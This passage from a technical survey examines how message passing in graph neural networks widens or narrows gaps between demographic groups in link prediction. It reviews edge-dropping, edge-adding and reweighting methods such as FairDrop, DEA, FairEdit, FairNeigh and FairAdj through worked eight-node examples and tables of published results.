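The upper limit holds, but the lower limit is wrong in general. It fails in a network made up of a pair of friends, one from each group, and a separate set of four mutual friends, two from each group. If every member of A has the feature 10 and every member of B has the feature −10, each person's average comes half from A and half from B, so everyone ends at 0 and the gap disappears. Yet the formula gives a gap of at least 3.3. The proof shows only that the shrinkage factor lies between −1 and 0.17 in this network. That range includes zero, but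 taking the absolute values of its endpoints wrongly excludes it. Li and colleagues use the lower limit to argue that reweighting can't achieve arbitrary fairness while keeping the original links. That may be true, but it does not follow from the theorem.

Their proof also contains a simpler and more useful quantity. Let $\beta_v$ be the share of node $v$'s average that comes from the other group, and let $\bar\beta_0$ and $\bar\beta_1$ be its means in the two groups. If everyone starts exactly at their group's mean, then

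$$\Delta' = \left|1 - \bar\beta_0 - \bar\beta_1\right| \cdot \lVert \mu_0 - \mu_1 \rVert_2$$

In the eight-node graph, $\beta_v$ is 1/5 for node 1, 0 for node 2 and 1/3 for nodes 3 and 4, which gives a mean of 0.217. Group B has the same mean, so the formula predicts a gap of 11.3. The observed gap is 12.3, and the difference comes from individual deviations.

This formula shows why more weight on cross-group links does not always help. The gap vanishes when the two shares add up to 1. Beyond that point, the groups swap sides and move apart again. If the three cross-group links in the eight-node graph get a larger weight and everything else stays the same, one round of averaging gives these gaps:

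| Weight of each cross-group link | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation gap | 12.3 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 5.9 |

A weight of 6 nearly closes the gap, but each node's value still identifies its group. Node 2 is still at 11, while the other three members of A have moved to between −3 and −5. Group B has the same values with opposite signs. FairAdj, the algorithm that Li and colleagues built on this analysis, adjusts the weights according to the predicted scores rather than simply raising cross-group weights.

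The theorem is more useful for explaining the gap than for predicting it. One very popular person raises $D_{\max}$ and pushes $\alpha_1$ towards 1, even if nobody else's average changes. With 64 numbers per representation, the error term grows to $16\sigma$, which can easily exceed the gap. The theorem also covers only the averaging step. In a full GNN layer, the learned weights can widen the remaining gap again.

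### Why a smaller gap can make groups easier to tell apart

Message passing can amplify bias, as researchers often write, even while the gap between two groups shrinks. How easily the groups can be told apart depends on the distance between them relative to the spread within each.

Suppose the mean of some feature differs by 1 between two groups, and individual values follow a bell curve around their group's mean with a standard deviation of 1. The best guess of someone's group from this feature is right 69% of the time. Now replace each person's value with the average over 20 people, including that person, 18 of whom belong to the person's own group. The distance between the means shrinks to 0.8, but averaging also cancels most of the individual variation. The standard deviation drops to 0.22, and the best guess is right 96% of the time. If only 12 of the 20 belong to the person's own group,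 the distance shrinks to 0.2 and the best guess is right 67% of the time.

Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, turned this into a condition. In their model of a random network, averaging makes the attribute easier to read off if

$$\zeta\,\kappa^2 > 1$$

Here $\kappa$ is the fraction of the distance between the means that remains after averaging, and $\zeta$ is the expected number of people in one average, for the group where this number is smaller. For two groups of equal size, $\kappa$ is roughly the assortativity coefficient $r$, so the condition becomes $r > 1/\sqrt{\zeta}$. With 20 people per average, an assortativity above about 0.22 is enough, and with 100 people, above 0.1. Pokec-z easily meets this condition, with around 20 friends per user and an assortativity of about 0.9 (if both regions have the same average number of ties per user).

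In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, message passing increased the parity gap more when homophily was higher, links were denser, the groups were closer in size or the network had more people. The simulations kept link density constant as networks grew, so people in larger networks also had more friends. The effect of network size may therefore not carry over to real networks, which can add users without giving anyone more friends.

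The condition also assumes that all members of a group have a similar mix of neighbours. In the eight-node graph they don't, and the features have little individual variation for averaging to cancel. The standard deviation within each group rises from 1.4 to 2.9 as the gap between the groups shrinks, so the groups become less distinct relative to their spread. Averaging therefore does not always amplify bias, even in a homophilic network.

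Lin and colleagues prove that the spread shrinks faster when people have more neighbours. However, they assume that the group centres stay put because the weights in each average add up to one. The eight-node graph is a counterexample, since its centres move from ±10 to ±6.15. Their theorem therefore applies only to the spread, and Jiang and colleagues' condition is the better guide because it includes both the shrinking spread and the moving centres.

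Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks*, compare repeated averaging to the flow of heat. Differences between close neighbours even out quickly, while differences between parts of the network with few links between them persist. If those parts are the sensitive groups, group membership is among the last information to fade. Some studies find that network structure amplifies bias and others that it reduces it, and Pérez-Peralta and colleagues call reconciling these findings an open problem. Comparing distance with spread resolves much of the conflict for a single round of averaging, but less for trained models with several layers.

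### Bias from features and bias from links

A sensitive attribute can affect a prediction through a person's own features, some of which may be proxies for it, or through the person's links. *Towards Fair Graph Prompting* (2025) separates the two in a formal bound, with one term for the bias already in the features and another for the bias that message passing adds layer by layer.

The links can create a gap between groups even if the features contain none. Suppose nodes 1 and 8 are the only engineers in the eight-node graph, and the only feature is 1 for engineers and 0 for everyone else. Both groups then have a mean of 0.25. After one round of averaging, A's mean is 0.34 and B's is 0.23, because node 1 has four friends, three of them in A, while node 8 has only one. A model that shows job ads to people with high values would favour group A, even though each group has one engineer.

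With real data, researchers usually estimate the contribution of the links by comparing an MLP with a GNN. Three papers report the following demographic parity gaps, in percentage points, for an MLP and then for a GCN:

| Dataset | Dai and Wang | Jiang and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 3.8 → 9.9 | 1.6 → 3.3 | 2.8 → 4.8 |
| Pokec-n | 3.3 → 9.6 | 1.5 → 3.5 | 6.6 → 7.8 |
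| NBA | 6.0 → 7.9 | 22.4 → 23.7 | 4.0 → 2.0 |

The figures in the last column come from *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024). The NBA dataset contains 403 basketball players and their Twitter ties. Its sensitive attribute is whether a player is from the United States, and the task is to predict whether his salary is above the median.

The gap grew in all six Pokec comparisons, by a factor of 1.2 to 2.9, although some differences are within the variation between runs. The NBA results are much less consistent. The MLP's gap alone ranges from 4.0 to 22.4, and in a dataset this small a handful of players can change it noticeably. The NBA network passes the threshold of Jiang and colleagues, but this does not establish that the gap should grow, because a readable attribute affects predictions only if it also helps to predict the label.

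As a control, Dai and Wang also gave an MLP extra inputs from DeepWalk, a method that describes each person's position in the network. This model had information about links but did no message passing. Its parity gap was 6.9 on Pokec-z and 8.7 on Pokec-n, well above the plain MLP's, and 10.9 on NBA, higher than the GCN's 7.9. Much of the extra bias therefore comes with the link information, and a platform would not avoid it by choosing a model without message passing. The link information also improved accuracy, which on Pokec-z was 65.3% for the plain MLP, 68.6% with the DeepWalk inputs and 70.2% for the GCN.

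Qian and colleagues argue that several standard datasets are poor tests of how network structure leads to unequal predictions. In the German credit data, for example, a GCN had a parity gap of 37 points, against 7 for an MLP, with almost the same accuracy. But the links join people with similar account records, so the result is not evidence about friendship networks. Qian and colleagues built seven new datasets, designing the links to amplify bias. The GCN had the larger parity gap in all seven, but because of that design, the results do not show how common amplification is.

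Sport, one of the seven datasets, shows how the parity gap can mislead. It contains 3,508 basketball and baseball players on Twitter. The task is to predict a player's sport, and race is the sensitive attribute. In the data, 92% of the white players play baseball, compared with 7% of the black players, so a perfect predictor would have a parity gap of 86 points. The gap rose from 30 points with the MLP to 81 with the GCN, which is closer to the real difference but doesn't exaggerate it. Accuracy also rose, from 67% to 95%, and the equal opportunity gap fell from 9.0 to 3.5.

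The results are more worrying on Occupation, a dataset of Twitter users in computer science or psychology. The GCN was better than the MLP overall but more uneven in whom it recognised correctly, with an equal opportunity gap between men and women of 16 points, compared with 13 for the MLP.

### Fewer ties, more errors

Unequal numbers of ties can harm a group even if group membership can't be inferred from the representations. The average for a person with few friends is noisier because it covers fewer people. Suppose each person's feature gives the right label 69% of the time and friends always share the same label. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, averaging raises the accuracy to 76% for someone with one friend and to 94% for someone with nine. If everyone in one group had one friend and everyone in the other had nine, the equal opportunity gap would be 18 points. The gap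 would be negligible if everyone had dozens of friends.

Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that well-connected nodes gain more from a GCN than poorly connected ones. This pattern depends on neighbours usually sharing a label. If neighbours usually have different labels, message passing mixes in misleading features, and a GNN may do no better than an MLP.

A simulated network in the benchmark of Qian and colleagues shows the effect under controlled conditions. It has 5,000 people in four subgroups of similar size, one for each combination of group and label. Among people with the negative label, two members of one group had a 0.8% chance of being linked, compared with 0.4% in the other group. Switching from the MLP to the GCN raised accuracy from 82% to 95% in the densely linked subgroup but only from 77% to 79% in the sparser one. It also widened the equal opportunity gap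 across the whole network from 4.4 to 10.4 points.

Averaging can also remove more of a minority's information than of the majority's. In the village with a 20% minority and random friendships, about eight of the 11 people in a minority member's average belong to the majority, but only two of the 11 in a majority member's average belong to the minority. One round of averaging therefore moves the minority's mean 73% of the way towards the majority's, but the majority's only 18% of the way towards the minority's. If the signs of a suitable candidate differ between the groups, the model loses more of the signs that apply to the minority.

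In link prediction, the number of ties can also affect the size of the scores. A standard GCN does not take a plain average. It divides each neighbour's contribution by the square root of both people's degrees:

$$h'_v = \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{h_u}{\sqrt{(d_v + 1)(d_u + 1)}}$$

where $d_v$ is the degree of $v$. If a person's friends have similar features and similar numbers of friends, the length of the person's representation grows with $\sqrt{d_v + 1}$. Someone with 99 friends then gets a representation twice as long as someone with 24, and twice the inner-product score with the same third person. This gives popular people an advantage within their own group as well as across groups. Plain averaging avoids it, because it divides by the person's own degree in full.

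Such differences can remain even between networks with the same homophily. In *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic networks modelled on political blogs, Facebook friendships and scientific co-authorship, with 1,024 combinations of group size and homophily for each. When homophily was constant, the fairness of link predictors still varied with other features of the network. Degree is one such feature, but two groups with the same average degree can still differ in effective resistance, a distance that takes into account all the paths between two people and is small when information passes easily between them.

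## Removing and adding links in the training graph

If a person's friends reveal the person's group, one remedy is to change the links used to train the model. The methods in this section edit the training copy of the graph without changing the real friendships. Some delete links at random, some learn which links to delete, and some also add links that don't exist in the real network.

### FairDrop

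Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, proposed a random deletion method with a bias against within-group links. It repeats three steps in every epoch, meaning every pass of training:

1. Build a mask, a table in which $m_{uv}$ is 1 if $u$ and $v$ belong to different groups and 0 if they belong to the same one.
2. Randomise the mask. Each entry keeps its value with probability $\frac12 + \delta$ and flips otherwise, where $\delta$ lies between 0 and $\frac12$.
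3. Multiply the adjacency matrix by the randomised mask, entry by entry. A link survives only if its mask entry is 1.

FairDrop keeps each cross-group link with probability $\frac12 + \delta$ and each within-group link with probability $\frac12 - \delta$. Pairs without a link have a 0 in the adjacency matrix, so FairDrop never adds links.

The second step comes from survey research, where it is called randomised response. A respondent tosses a coin to decide whether to answer a sensitive question truthfully or let a second toss pick the answer. With fair coins, the answer is true three times in four (Spinelli and colleagues mistakenly give two thirds), which corresponds to $\delta = \frac14$, the setting in their main experiments.

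In the eight-node graph, setting $\delta = \frac14$ keeps on average 1.5 of the six within-group links and 2.25 of the three cross-group links. The last column below gives the average representation gap after one round of plain averaging over the remaining links.

| Setting | Within-group links kept | Cross-group links kept | Chance that node 2 has no link | Representation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
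| No deletion | 6 | 3 | 0% | 12.3 |
| $\delta = 0$ | 3 | 1.5 | 50% | 14.7 |
| $\delta = 1/4$ | 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 10.4 |
| $\delta = 1/2$ | 0 | 3 | 100% | 5.0 |

Unbiased deletion ($\delta = 0$) widens the gap, because people with fewer neighbours keep more of their own features. FairDrop's bias has to offset this before it can narrow the gap. At $\delta = \frac12$, all of the remaining gap comes from nodes 2 and 8, which have lost their only link and keep their original values.

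Drawing a new graph each epoch reduces the problem of isolated nodes. At $\delta = \frac14$, node 2 has no neighbour in three epochs out of four, but over 200 epochs it is still linked to node 1 in about 50 of them. Redrawing the graph also gives the model many variants of the same network, which makes it harder to memorise any one of them, so Spinelli and colleagues describe FairDrop as a form of data augmentation.

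The right $\delta$ depends on the share $w$ of links that stay within groups. FairDrop keeps a share $\frac12 - \delta(2w - 1)$ of all links, and the two kinds of link become equally common on average at $\delta = w - \frac12$. For the eight-node graph this value is 1/6, so $\delta = \frac14$ leaves more links between groups than within them on average. For Pokec-z, where $w = 0.95$, the value is 0.45, and FairDrop would have to remove about 90% of the friendships. At $\delta = \frac14$ it would remove 72%, and 86% of the remaining links would still be within a region.

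Caldart, Pasa and colleagues, in *Biased Edge Dropout in NIFTY for Fair Graph Representation Learning*, objected that FairDrop offers no separate control over how many links it perturbs. They added a drop rate, which sets the share of links to delete at random. Their version then checks whether at least $\frac12 + \delta$ of the deleted links were within-group, where a larger $\delta$ means a stronger bias. If too few were, it restores some of the deleted cross-group links and deletes within-group ones instead. They built this into NIFTY, a method that trains a GNN to give each person similar representations in the original graph and in a perturbed copy. On Pokec with a drop rate of 0.1, the strongest bias cut the equal opportunity gap from 0.70 to 0.17 percentage points and lowered AUC from 67.2% to 66.9%. With a drop rate of 0.2, the same bias raised the gap from 0.56 to 0.74 points. All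 these gaps are below one percentage point, so neither change matters much.

### FairDrop's original tests

The 2021 link prediction tests used three citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, with between 2,110 and 19,717 papers. The "sensitive attribute" was a paper's topic. Nobody is wronged if chemistry papers mostly cite chemistry papers, so these tests show whether the method changes scores, and little about fairness to people. With a GCN, the parity gaps for pairs were as follows, in percentage points:

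| Dataset | No deletion | Unbiased deletion | FairDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 53.5 | 56.4 | 52.9 |
| Citeseer | 42.6 | 44.9 | 42.6 |
| PubMed | 43.9 | 43.7 | 42.5 |

FairDrop beat unbiased deletion on all three, but it improved on no deletion by at most 1.4 points. On Cora and Citeseer, unbiased deletion widened the gap and biasing the deletion narrowed it again, much as in the eight-node graph. AUC rose slightly, from 88.0% to 90.1% on Cora, but unbiased deletion achieved the same. FairDrop's clearest advantage was speed. It trained on Cora in 2 seconds, while FairAdj, the reweighting method of Li and colleagues, took 16 or 41.

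Spinelli and colleagues also combined FairDrop with node2vec and tested how well a classifier could predict the sensitive attribute from the resulting representations. On a co-authorship network of 3,980 researchers, with the continent of their institution as the attribute, a neural network scored 34% on representations from FairDrop and 74% on those from Fairwalk, the earlier method of Rahman and colleagues. FairDrop was less accurate at predicting links, at 88% against Fairwalk's 94%. On a Facebook network with gender as the attribute, the classifier scored 50% with FairDrop, no better than guessing, and 59% with Fairwalk. But when the classifier was given the representations of two linked users together, it recovered gender 99% of the time with either method, perhaps because it memorised users who appear in many links. The published comparison leaves out plain node2vec, so it is unclear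 how much of the protection came from FairDrop.

FairDrop's later results were weaker. In 2023, three members or collaborators of the original team ran it with a GCN on the same co-authorship network, this time for link prediction. The parity gap fell from 38.2 to 27.7 points, but unbiased deletion alone cut it to 30.1, and AUC dropped from 86.3% to 80.8%. The average researcher in this network has only 3.5 ties, which leaves few to delete.

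*How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* examined what happens when predictions feed back into a network, comparing several link predictors on an artificial network with three groups. A plain GCN strongly reinforced within-group links, and retraining it made the network even more homophilic. With FairDrop, the reinforcement was weaker and more even across pairs of groups.

### Learning which links to delete

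FairDrop treats every within-group link alike. The 2023 method, by Spinelli, Bianchini and Scardapane (2023), in *Drop Edges and Adapt*, or DEA, starts from a trained GNN and learns which links it can do without. For each existing link, a small neural network called the Sampler takes the representations of the two people and produces a score $z_{uv}$. Then

$$\tilde m_{uv} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{z_{uv} + G}{\tau}\right), \qquad \hat m_{uv} = 1 \text{ if } \tilde m_{uv} \ge 0.5, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

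where $G$ is random noise and $\tau$ a temperature that falls from 5 to 1 during training. The GNN sees only the hard values $\hat m_{uv}$, so each link is either present or absent. A hard cut-off has no useful gradient, however: nudging a score usually changes nothing, and occasionally flips a link. During the backward pass, when training works out how to adjust the weights, DEA therefore treats the cut-off as if it let gradients straight through to the soft value $\tilde m_{uv}$. This lets ordinary gradient training adjust a discrete graph.

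A penalty tells the Sampler and the GNN what to aim for. Let $e_{uv}$ be 1 for a within-group link and 0 for a cross-group link, and let $\beta_{uv}$ be the predicted probability of the link minus the threshold for predicting one. The penalty is the absolute covariance

$$\text{CovM} = \left|\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v) \in E}(e_{uv} - \bar e)\,\beta_{uv}\right|$$

where $E$ is the set of links and $\bar e$ the average of $e_{uv}$. This looks more exotic than it is. If a share $w$ of the links is within-group, CovM equals $w(1-w)$ times the difference between the average prediction for within-group links and for cross-group links. The threshold cancels out. Because the sum in the published formula covers only real links, the penalty there is the equal opportunity gap for pairs times a constant. The constant shrinks in very homophilic networks, from 0.22 in the eight-node graph to 0.05 at $w =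 0.95$, so the penalty needs a larger weight exactly where homophily is strongest.

A second version, CovG, has one indicator per group, equal to 1 if at least one end of the link belongs to that group, and averages the resulting covariances. The indicators always add up to 1 for a within-group link and 2 for a cross-group link, so CovG as published equals CovM divided by the number of groups. Spinelli and colleagues credit CovG with more expressive power, but any difference in results must come from tuning, chance or code that departs from the formula.

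DEA removes only about 10% of the links. With a GCN and CovM, it cut the parity gap from 42.6 to 25.3 points on Citeseer and from 38.2 to 23.7 on the co-authorship network, with AUC within two points of the plain GCN's. These reductions are much larger than FairDrop's. But the gap rose from 43.9 to 45.0 on PubMed and from 0.7 to 1.6 on the Facebook network, although the largest difference between any two combinations of genders there fell from 7.5 to 6.1.

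Spinelli and colleagues then switched off parts of DEA on Citeseer:

| Version | Parity gap for pairs |
|---|---|
| Full DEA with CovM | 25.3 |
| Penalty only, no deletion | 30.9 |
| Deletion only, no penalty | 29.3 |
| Neither | 45.2 |
| Full DEA, trained from scratch | 45.5 |

Deletion and the penalty each achieve most of the reduction alone, so adding deletion to the penalty contributes less than six points. Learned deletion also narrows the gap even when the training objective has no fairness term. The gain disappears if DEA trains from scratch instead of fine-tuning an existing model, so a better graph alone can't explain it.

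### Deleting or adding: the eight-node graph

Deletion can't help someone who has no cross-group links to keep. Node 2 is such a person, with one friend in its own group. Suppose an editor deletes two within-group links, or instead adds a single cross-group link between nodes 2 and 8:

| Edit | Links | Assortativity | Representation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.33 | 12.3 |
| Delete 1-2 and 5-8 | 7 | 0.14 | 11.25 |
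| Delete 1-3 and 5-7 | 7 | 0.14 | 9.75 |
| Add 2-8 | 10 | 0.20 | 8.8 |

Deleting links 1-2 and 5-8 cuts assortativity to 1/7, the lowest value in the table, but barely narrows the gap. Node 2's average falls from 11 to its own feature, 10, and node 8's rises from −11 to −10, which accounts for about half of the small drop. The rest comes from nodes 1 and 5, which now give more weight to each other. Adding link 2-8 leaves assortativity higher, at 1/5, but narrows the gap more, because node 2's average falls from 11 to (10 + 12 − 10) / 3 = 4 and node 8's rises from −11 to −4.

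Two deletions with the same effect on assortativity can have different effects on the gap. Deleting link 1-3 works better than deleting link 1-2 because node 3 has a friend in group B, whose feature then counts for half of node 3's average instead of a third. Lower homophily does not always mean a smaller gap, because assortativity is calculated from links across the whole network, whereas message passing averages over each person's neighbours.

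The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better protection either, because a classifier could still easily tell the groups apart. After the addition, all of group A is still above zero and all of group B below it. The standard deviation within each group has also fallen from 2.9 to 0.7, so the groups are more distinct relative to their spread than before.

In the synthetic networks of Marey and colleagues, assortativity predicted the parity gaps of standard link predictors well, alone accounting for 81% to 97% of what a full set of structural measures could explain. However, those networks differed in how they grew, and nobody had edited them to lower their assortativity. Even there, with assortativity held constant, parity was worse in networks where the groups differed more in the diversity of their neighbourhoods or in how information flowed to them.

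*FnRGNN* (2025), a GNN that predicts a number for each person, takes the opposite approach and gives cross-group links less weight to reduce bias. In the eight-node graph, removing these links would raise the gap to 21, which is larger than the gap before any averaging.

### Choosing links to add

*FairEdit* (Loveland, Pan and colleagues, 2022) argues for adding links, using the example of redlining, the practice of denying loans and insurance to certain neighbourhoods. Data from a segregated city may lack ties that people would have formed under fairer conditions, and reweighting cannot add them. The paper answers Li and colleagues' worry about fictitious links by arguing that additions can improve performance, but the work it cites is about adversarial attacks on graph models, and shows how much damage a few well-chosen false links can do.

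The brute-force method tests every pair of nodes in turn, deleting the link between them if there is one and adding one if there isn't. It keeps the single change that scores best on counterfactual fairness, measured as the share of people whose predicted label changes when the model receives the opposite value of their sensitive attribute. It then repeats the search until it has made ten edits.

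The eight-node graph has 28 pairs of nodes to try. A credit dataset with 30,000 people has about 450 million pairs. Each pair requires new predictions, and Loveland and colleagues could not run the search on this dataset.

FairEdit replaces the search with a gradient:

1. Make a perturbed graph $G^*$ by randomly adding some cross-group links and deleting some within-group links.
2. Run the model $f$ on both graphs and compute $L = \lVert f(G) - f(G^*) \rVert_1$, the total change in its predictions.
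3. Find the edited link for which the gradient of $L$ is largest in absolute value, and make that one edit permanent.
4. Train for another epoch and repeat until the planned number of edits is complete.

Because links are either present or absent, FairEdit first learns a soft mask over them for five rounds to obtain usable gradients. Each edit then takes only a few runs of the model. FairEdit must still store the candidate links, whose number grows with the square of the network's size in the worst case.

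This is a loose proxy for fairness because $L$ measures how much the predictions change, regardless of whether the change favours either group. The sensitive attribute affects only the choice of candidates. Taking the absolute value also discards the gradient's sign, so a large value identifies an influential link but doesn't show that the edit helps. Loveland and colleagues describe the gradients as noisy.

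Across three datasets and three kinds of GNN, the parity gap fell in six of nine comparisons and rose in three. One dataset covers 18,876 defendants released on bail, with race as the sensitive attribute. On this dataset, the GCN's gap fell from 9.9 to 7.8 points and its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 0.77 to 0.81. On the German credit data, the GCN's gap rose from 40.6 to 44.8 points. None of the three datasets is a social network, because their links join people with similar records.

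Brute force did no better, which suggests that the noisy gradient isn't the only problem. Even counterfactual fairness, the measure it targeted, barely changed. Ten edits are probably too few to matter in a graph like the German one, which has more than 22,000 links. The only large improvement in the parity gap, from 9.9 to 0.4 points on the bail data, may be a copying error, because its row of results is almost identical to the row for a different model.

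Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness*, balance each person's neighbourhood separately. They call a neighbourhood exactly fair if every group is equally common in it. In Cora, about 90% of neighbourhoods contain only one group. For link prediction, their method FairNeigh uses a weaker target and balances only the two most common groups. For each person, it adds enough neighbours from the second most common group to match the number from the most common. It chooses them at random from friends of friends, and those who share more friends with the person are more likely to be chosen.

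In the eight-node graph, nodes 3 and 4 already have one neighbour from each group. Node 1 has three neighbours from A and one from B, so it gains two of nodes 6, 7 and 8. Node 2 has one from A and gains node 5, the only member of B among its neighbours' neighbours. After the same procedure for group B, the representation gap falls to between 6.2 and 6.4, depending on the random draw. In total, the procedure adds six invented neighbours to a network with nine links. The user can then choose what fraction of the original and of the invented neighbours to keep, so the final neighbourhoods may be less balanced.

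Chen and colleagues also treat the invented links as true ones when training the link predictor. They expect many of these to be real links they had hidden for testing, since people with shared friends are often friends. The additions improve accuracy when that guess is right, but otherwise the model learns from friendships that don't exist, and people in segregated neighbourhoods get the most of these.

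On a Facebook network with gender as the attribute, FairNeigh lowered a GCN's parity gap from 0.54 to 0.09 points and raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.75. On a retweet network, the gap fell from 47 to 29 points and AUC rose by 0.01. But the gap rose from 37.0 to 40.9 points on Cora and from 37.0 to 38.8 on Citeseer, while AUC improved by about 0.05 on each. In the same tests, FairDrop had an even larger gap than FairNeigh on both datasets, contrary to FairDrop's original results. The plain GCN was weak, with an AUC of 0.84 on Cora compared with 0.88 in the FairDrop paper. A weak predictor separates pairs less sharply and so tends to have a smaller parity gap, which makes any method that improves accuracy look less fair by comparison.

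### Sparing links that carry the label

A link between two friends of the same gender who work in the same field can help a model predict the field, but it also carries gender information that can bias the model. FairDrop is as likely to delete this link as any other link between people of the same gender.

Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and colleagues (2026), in *Homophily-aware Supervised Contrastive Counterfactual Augmented Fair Graph Neural Network*, try to spare them. Their method first trains a GNN to predict everyone's label. In phase one, it deletes every link between two people who have the same sensitive attribute but different predicted labels. This phase needs only one pass over the links and has no settings to tune. In phase two, the method trains a new model on the edited graph, with extra terms in the objective that push information about the label and the sensitive attribute into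 separate parts of each representation.

Suppose nodes 1, 3, 5 and 7 suit a job and the others don't. Phase one deletes the links 1-2, 1-4, 5-6 and 5-8. The within-group share of links falls from 6/9 to 2/5, the share of links between people with the same label rises from 5/9 to 1, and the representation gap falls to 8.7. The deletions also cut off nodes 2 and 8, this time permanently, because the method doesn't use a fresh graph each epoch.

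If the predicted labels are right, this kind of deletion always raises label homophily and never raises sensitive homophily, as Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues prove. They measured both shares before and after editing, and also ran their full method with and without phase one:

| Dataset | Within-group share | Same-label share | Parity gap without editing | With editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.80 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.62 | 5.35 | 2.86 |
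| Bail | 0.53 → 0.49 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 5.13 | 5.64 |
| Credit default | 0.89 → 0.86 | 0.67 → 0.69 | 6.91 | 2.93 |
| NBA | 0.72 → 0.59 | 0.40 → 0.48 | 5.33 | 5.16 |
| Pokec-n | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 1.52 | 1.31 |

The method deleted many links on Pokec-n, even though the measured changes are small. Every deleted link was within-group, so the fall in the within-group share from 0.95 to 0.93 means that the method deleted roughly 29% of all links (rounding allows anything from 15% to 40%). If its label predictions had been correct, deleting this many links should have raised the same-label share to nearly 0.9 or above. The share rose only to 0.76, so the method probably deleted many links between people with the same label. This is plausible because even the final model's balanced accuracy, its average accuracy over the two labels, was only 64%.

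Editing clearly narrowed the parity gap on the two credit datasets but barely narrowed it on NBA and Pokec-n, the only social networks among the five datasets. It cut the equal opportunity gap on NBA from 8.2 to 4.7 points, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only five random splits and about 400 players. The benefit also depends on the rest of the method. When Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues added phase one to CAF, the older model they built on, the parity gap on the German data rose from 4.5 to 6.8 points, and the equal opportunity gap on NBA rose from 4.3 to 8.3.

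### Targeting hubs and triangles

*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* selects links by their position instead. It marks a within-group link as bias-prone if at least one end is a hub or if the two people have a friend in common. The reasoning is that hubs pass information to many people and that triangles keep it circulating among the same three. In each message-passing step, the method drops a marked link with a probability of 10% to 30% and otherwise reduces its weight to between 0.7 and 0.9. All other links keep their full weight. The method also adds a penalty on the parity gap and increases this penalty over the first 100 epochs.

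About half of all people count as "hubs" under this rule, because a hub is anyone whose number of ties is above a cut-off, and the tested cut-offs lie between the 40th and 60th percentile. In the eight-node graph, every within-group link touches node 1 or node 5, so the rule would mark all of them.

The full method had a smaller parity gap than a plain GCN on all five test datasets and was also more accurate. The ablations, which switch off one part at a time, suggest that the filtering contributed little to the improvement. These are the parity gaps in percentage points. Income is a census dataset with race as the sensitive attribute.

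| Dataset | Full method | No filtering | Random filtering | No parity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 2.29 | 9.20 | 7.43 | 6.54 |
| German credit | 3.12 | 1.74 | 2.12 | 4.47 |
| Credit default | 1.48 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 8.91 |
| Income | 3.38 | 2.88 | 3.25 | 21.84 |
| Pokec-n | 1.11 | 1.42 | 1.06 | 0.57 |

On German credit, Credit default and Income, the gap was smaller without filtering. Filtering the same number of links at random did slightly better than targeted filtering on every dataset except NBA. On Credit default and Income, almost all the improvement came from the penalty, which doesn't require changing the graph. Targeted filtering clearly succeeded only on NBA, but the NBA test set contains only about 100 players, and most other settings of the method gave gaps of 5 to 9 points there.

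## Reweighting existing links

Deleting a link is the extreme case of lowering its weight. FairAdj, Fairwalk and CrossWalk instead keep every link in the training graph and change only how much each one counts. Two other families of methods, one based on optimal transport and the other on a distance between whole groups, also reweight links but can create new ones too.

### How FairAdj works

A GNN that averages over neighbours uses a normalised adjacency matrix $\tilde A$, where $\tilde A_{vu}$ is the share of node $v$'s average that comes from node $u$. In the eight-node graph, node 1's row has five entries of 1/5, one for itself and one for each friend. Li and colleagues learn these shares because their Theorem 4.1 relates the representation gap to the weight of cross-group links.

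FairAdj has two objectives. The first is accuracy. Its GNN is a variational graph autoencoder, a two-layer model that gives each person a probability distribution over representations and learns to reconstruct the network from them. Training raises

$$L_{util} = E[\log p(A \mid Z)] - KL\left[q(Z \mid X, \tilde A)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,1)\right]$$

where $X$ holds the features, $q$ is the distribution that the GNN produces and $Z$ contains representations drawn from it. The first term is high when real links get high probabilities and other pairs get low ones. The second term is a penalty that keeps the distributions close to a standard bell curve.

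The second objective is fairness. With $\hat a_{vu} = z_v^\top z_u$ as the raw score of a pair, FairAdj adjusts $\tilde A$ to lower

$$L_{fair} = \left|E[\hat a_{vu} \mid S(v) = S(u)] - E[\hat a_{vu} \mid S(v) \neq S(u)]\right|$$

The averages cover all pairs, linked or not. This measure is the parity gap for pairs, except that it uses raw products instead of probabilities. The two measures can diverge, as they did in the eight-node graph after one round of plain averaging.

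Two constraints limit what FairAdj can do to $\tilde A$:

- An entry that starts at zero stays at zero, so no new links appear.
- Every row sums to one and has no negative entries, so each node still takes an average.

Li and colleagues saw values explode during training when they applied no constraints. The rows are independent, so $\tilde A$ does not have to stay symmetric. For example, node 3's weight for node 7 can be large while node 7's weight for node 3 is small.

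Training alternates between the two objectives:

1. Hold $\tilde A$ fixed and train the GNN for $T_1$ epochs to raise $L_{util}$.
2. Hold the GNN fixed, compute the gradient of $L_{fair}$ for each non-zero entry of $\tilde A$, and take a step that lowers the loss.
3. Project each row back onto the constraints. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T_2$ epochs.
4. Return to step 1 until both the GNN and the weights have settled.

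The projection replaces a row with the nearest valid one. Sort the row's values after the gradient step as $e_1 \ge e_2 \ge \dots \ge e_n$. Let $\gamma$ be the number of positions $j$ for which

$$e_j + \frac{1}{j}\left(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{j} e_i\right) \ge 0, \qquad \text{and let} \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{\gamma} e_i\right)$$

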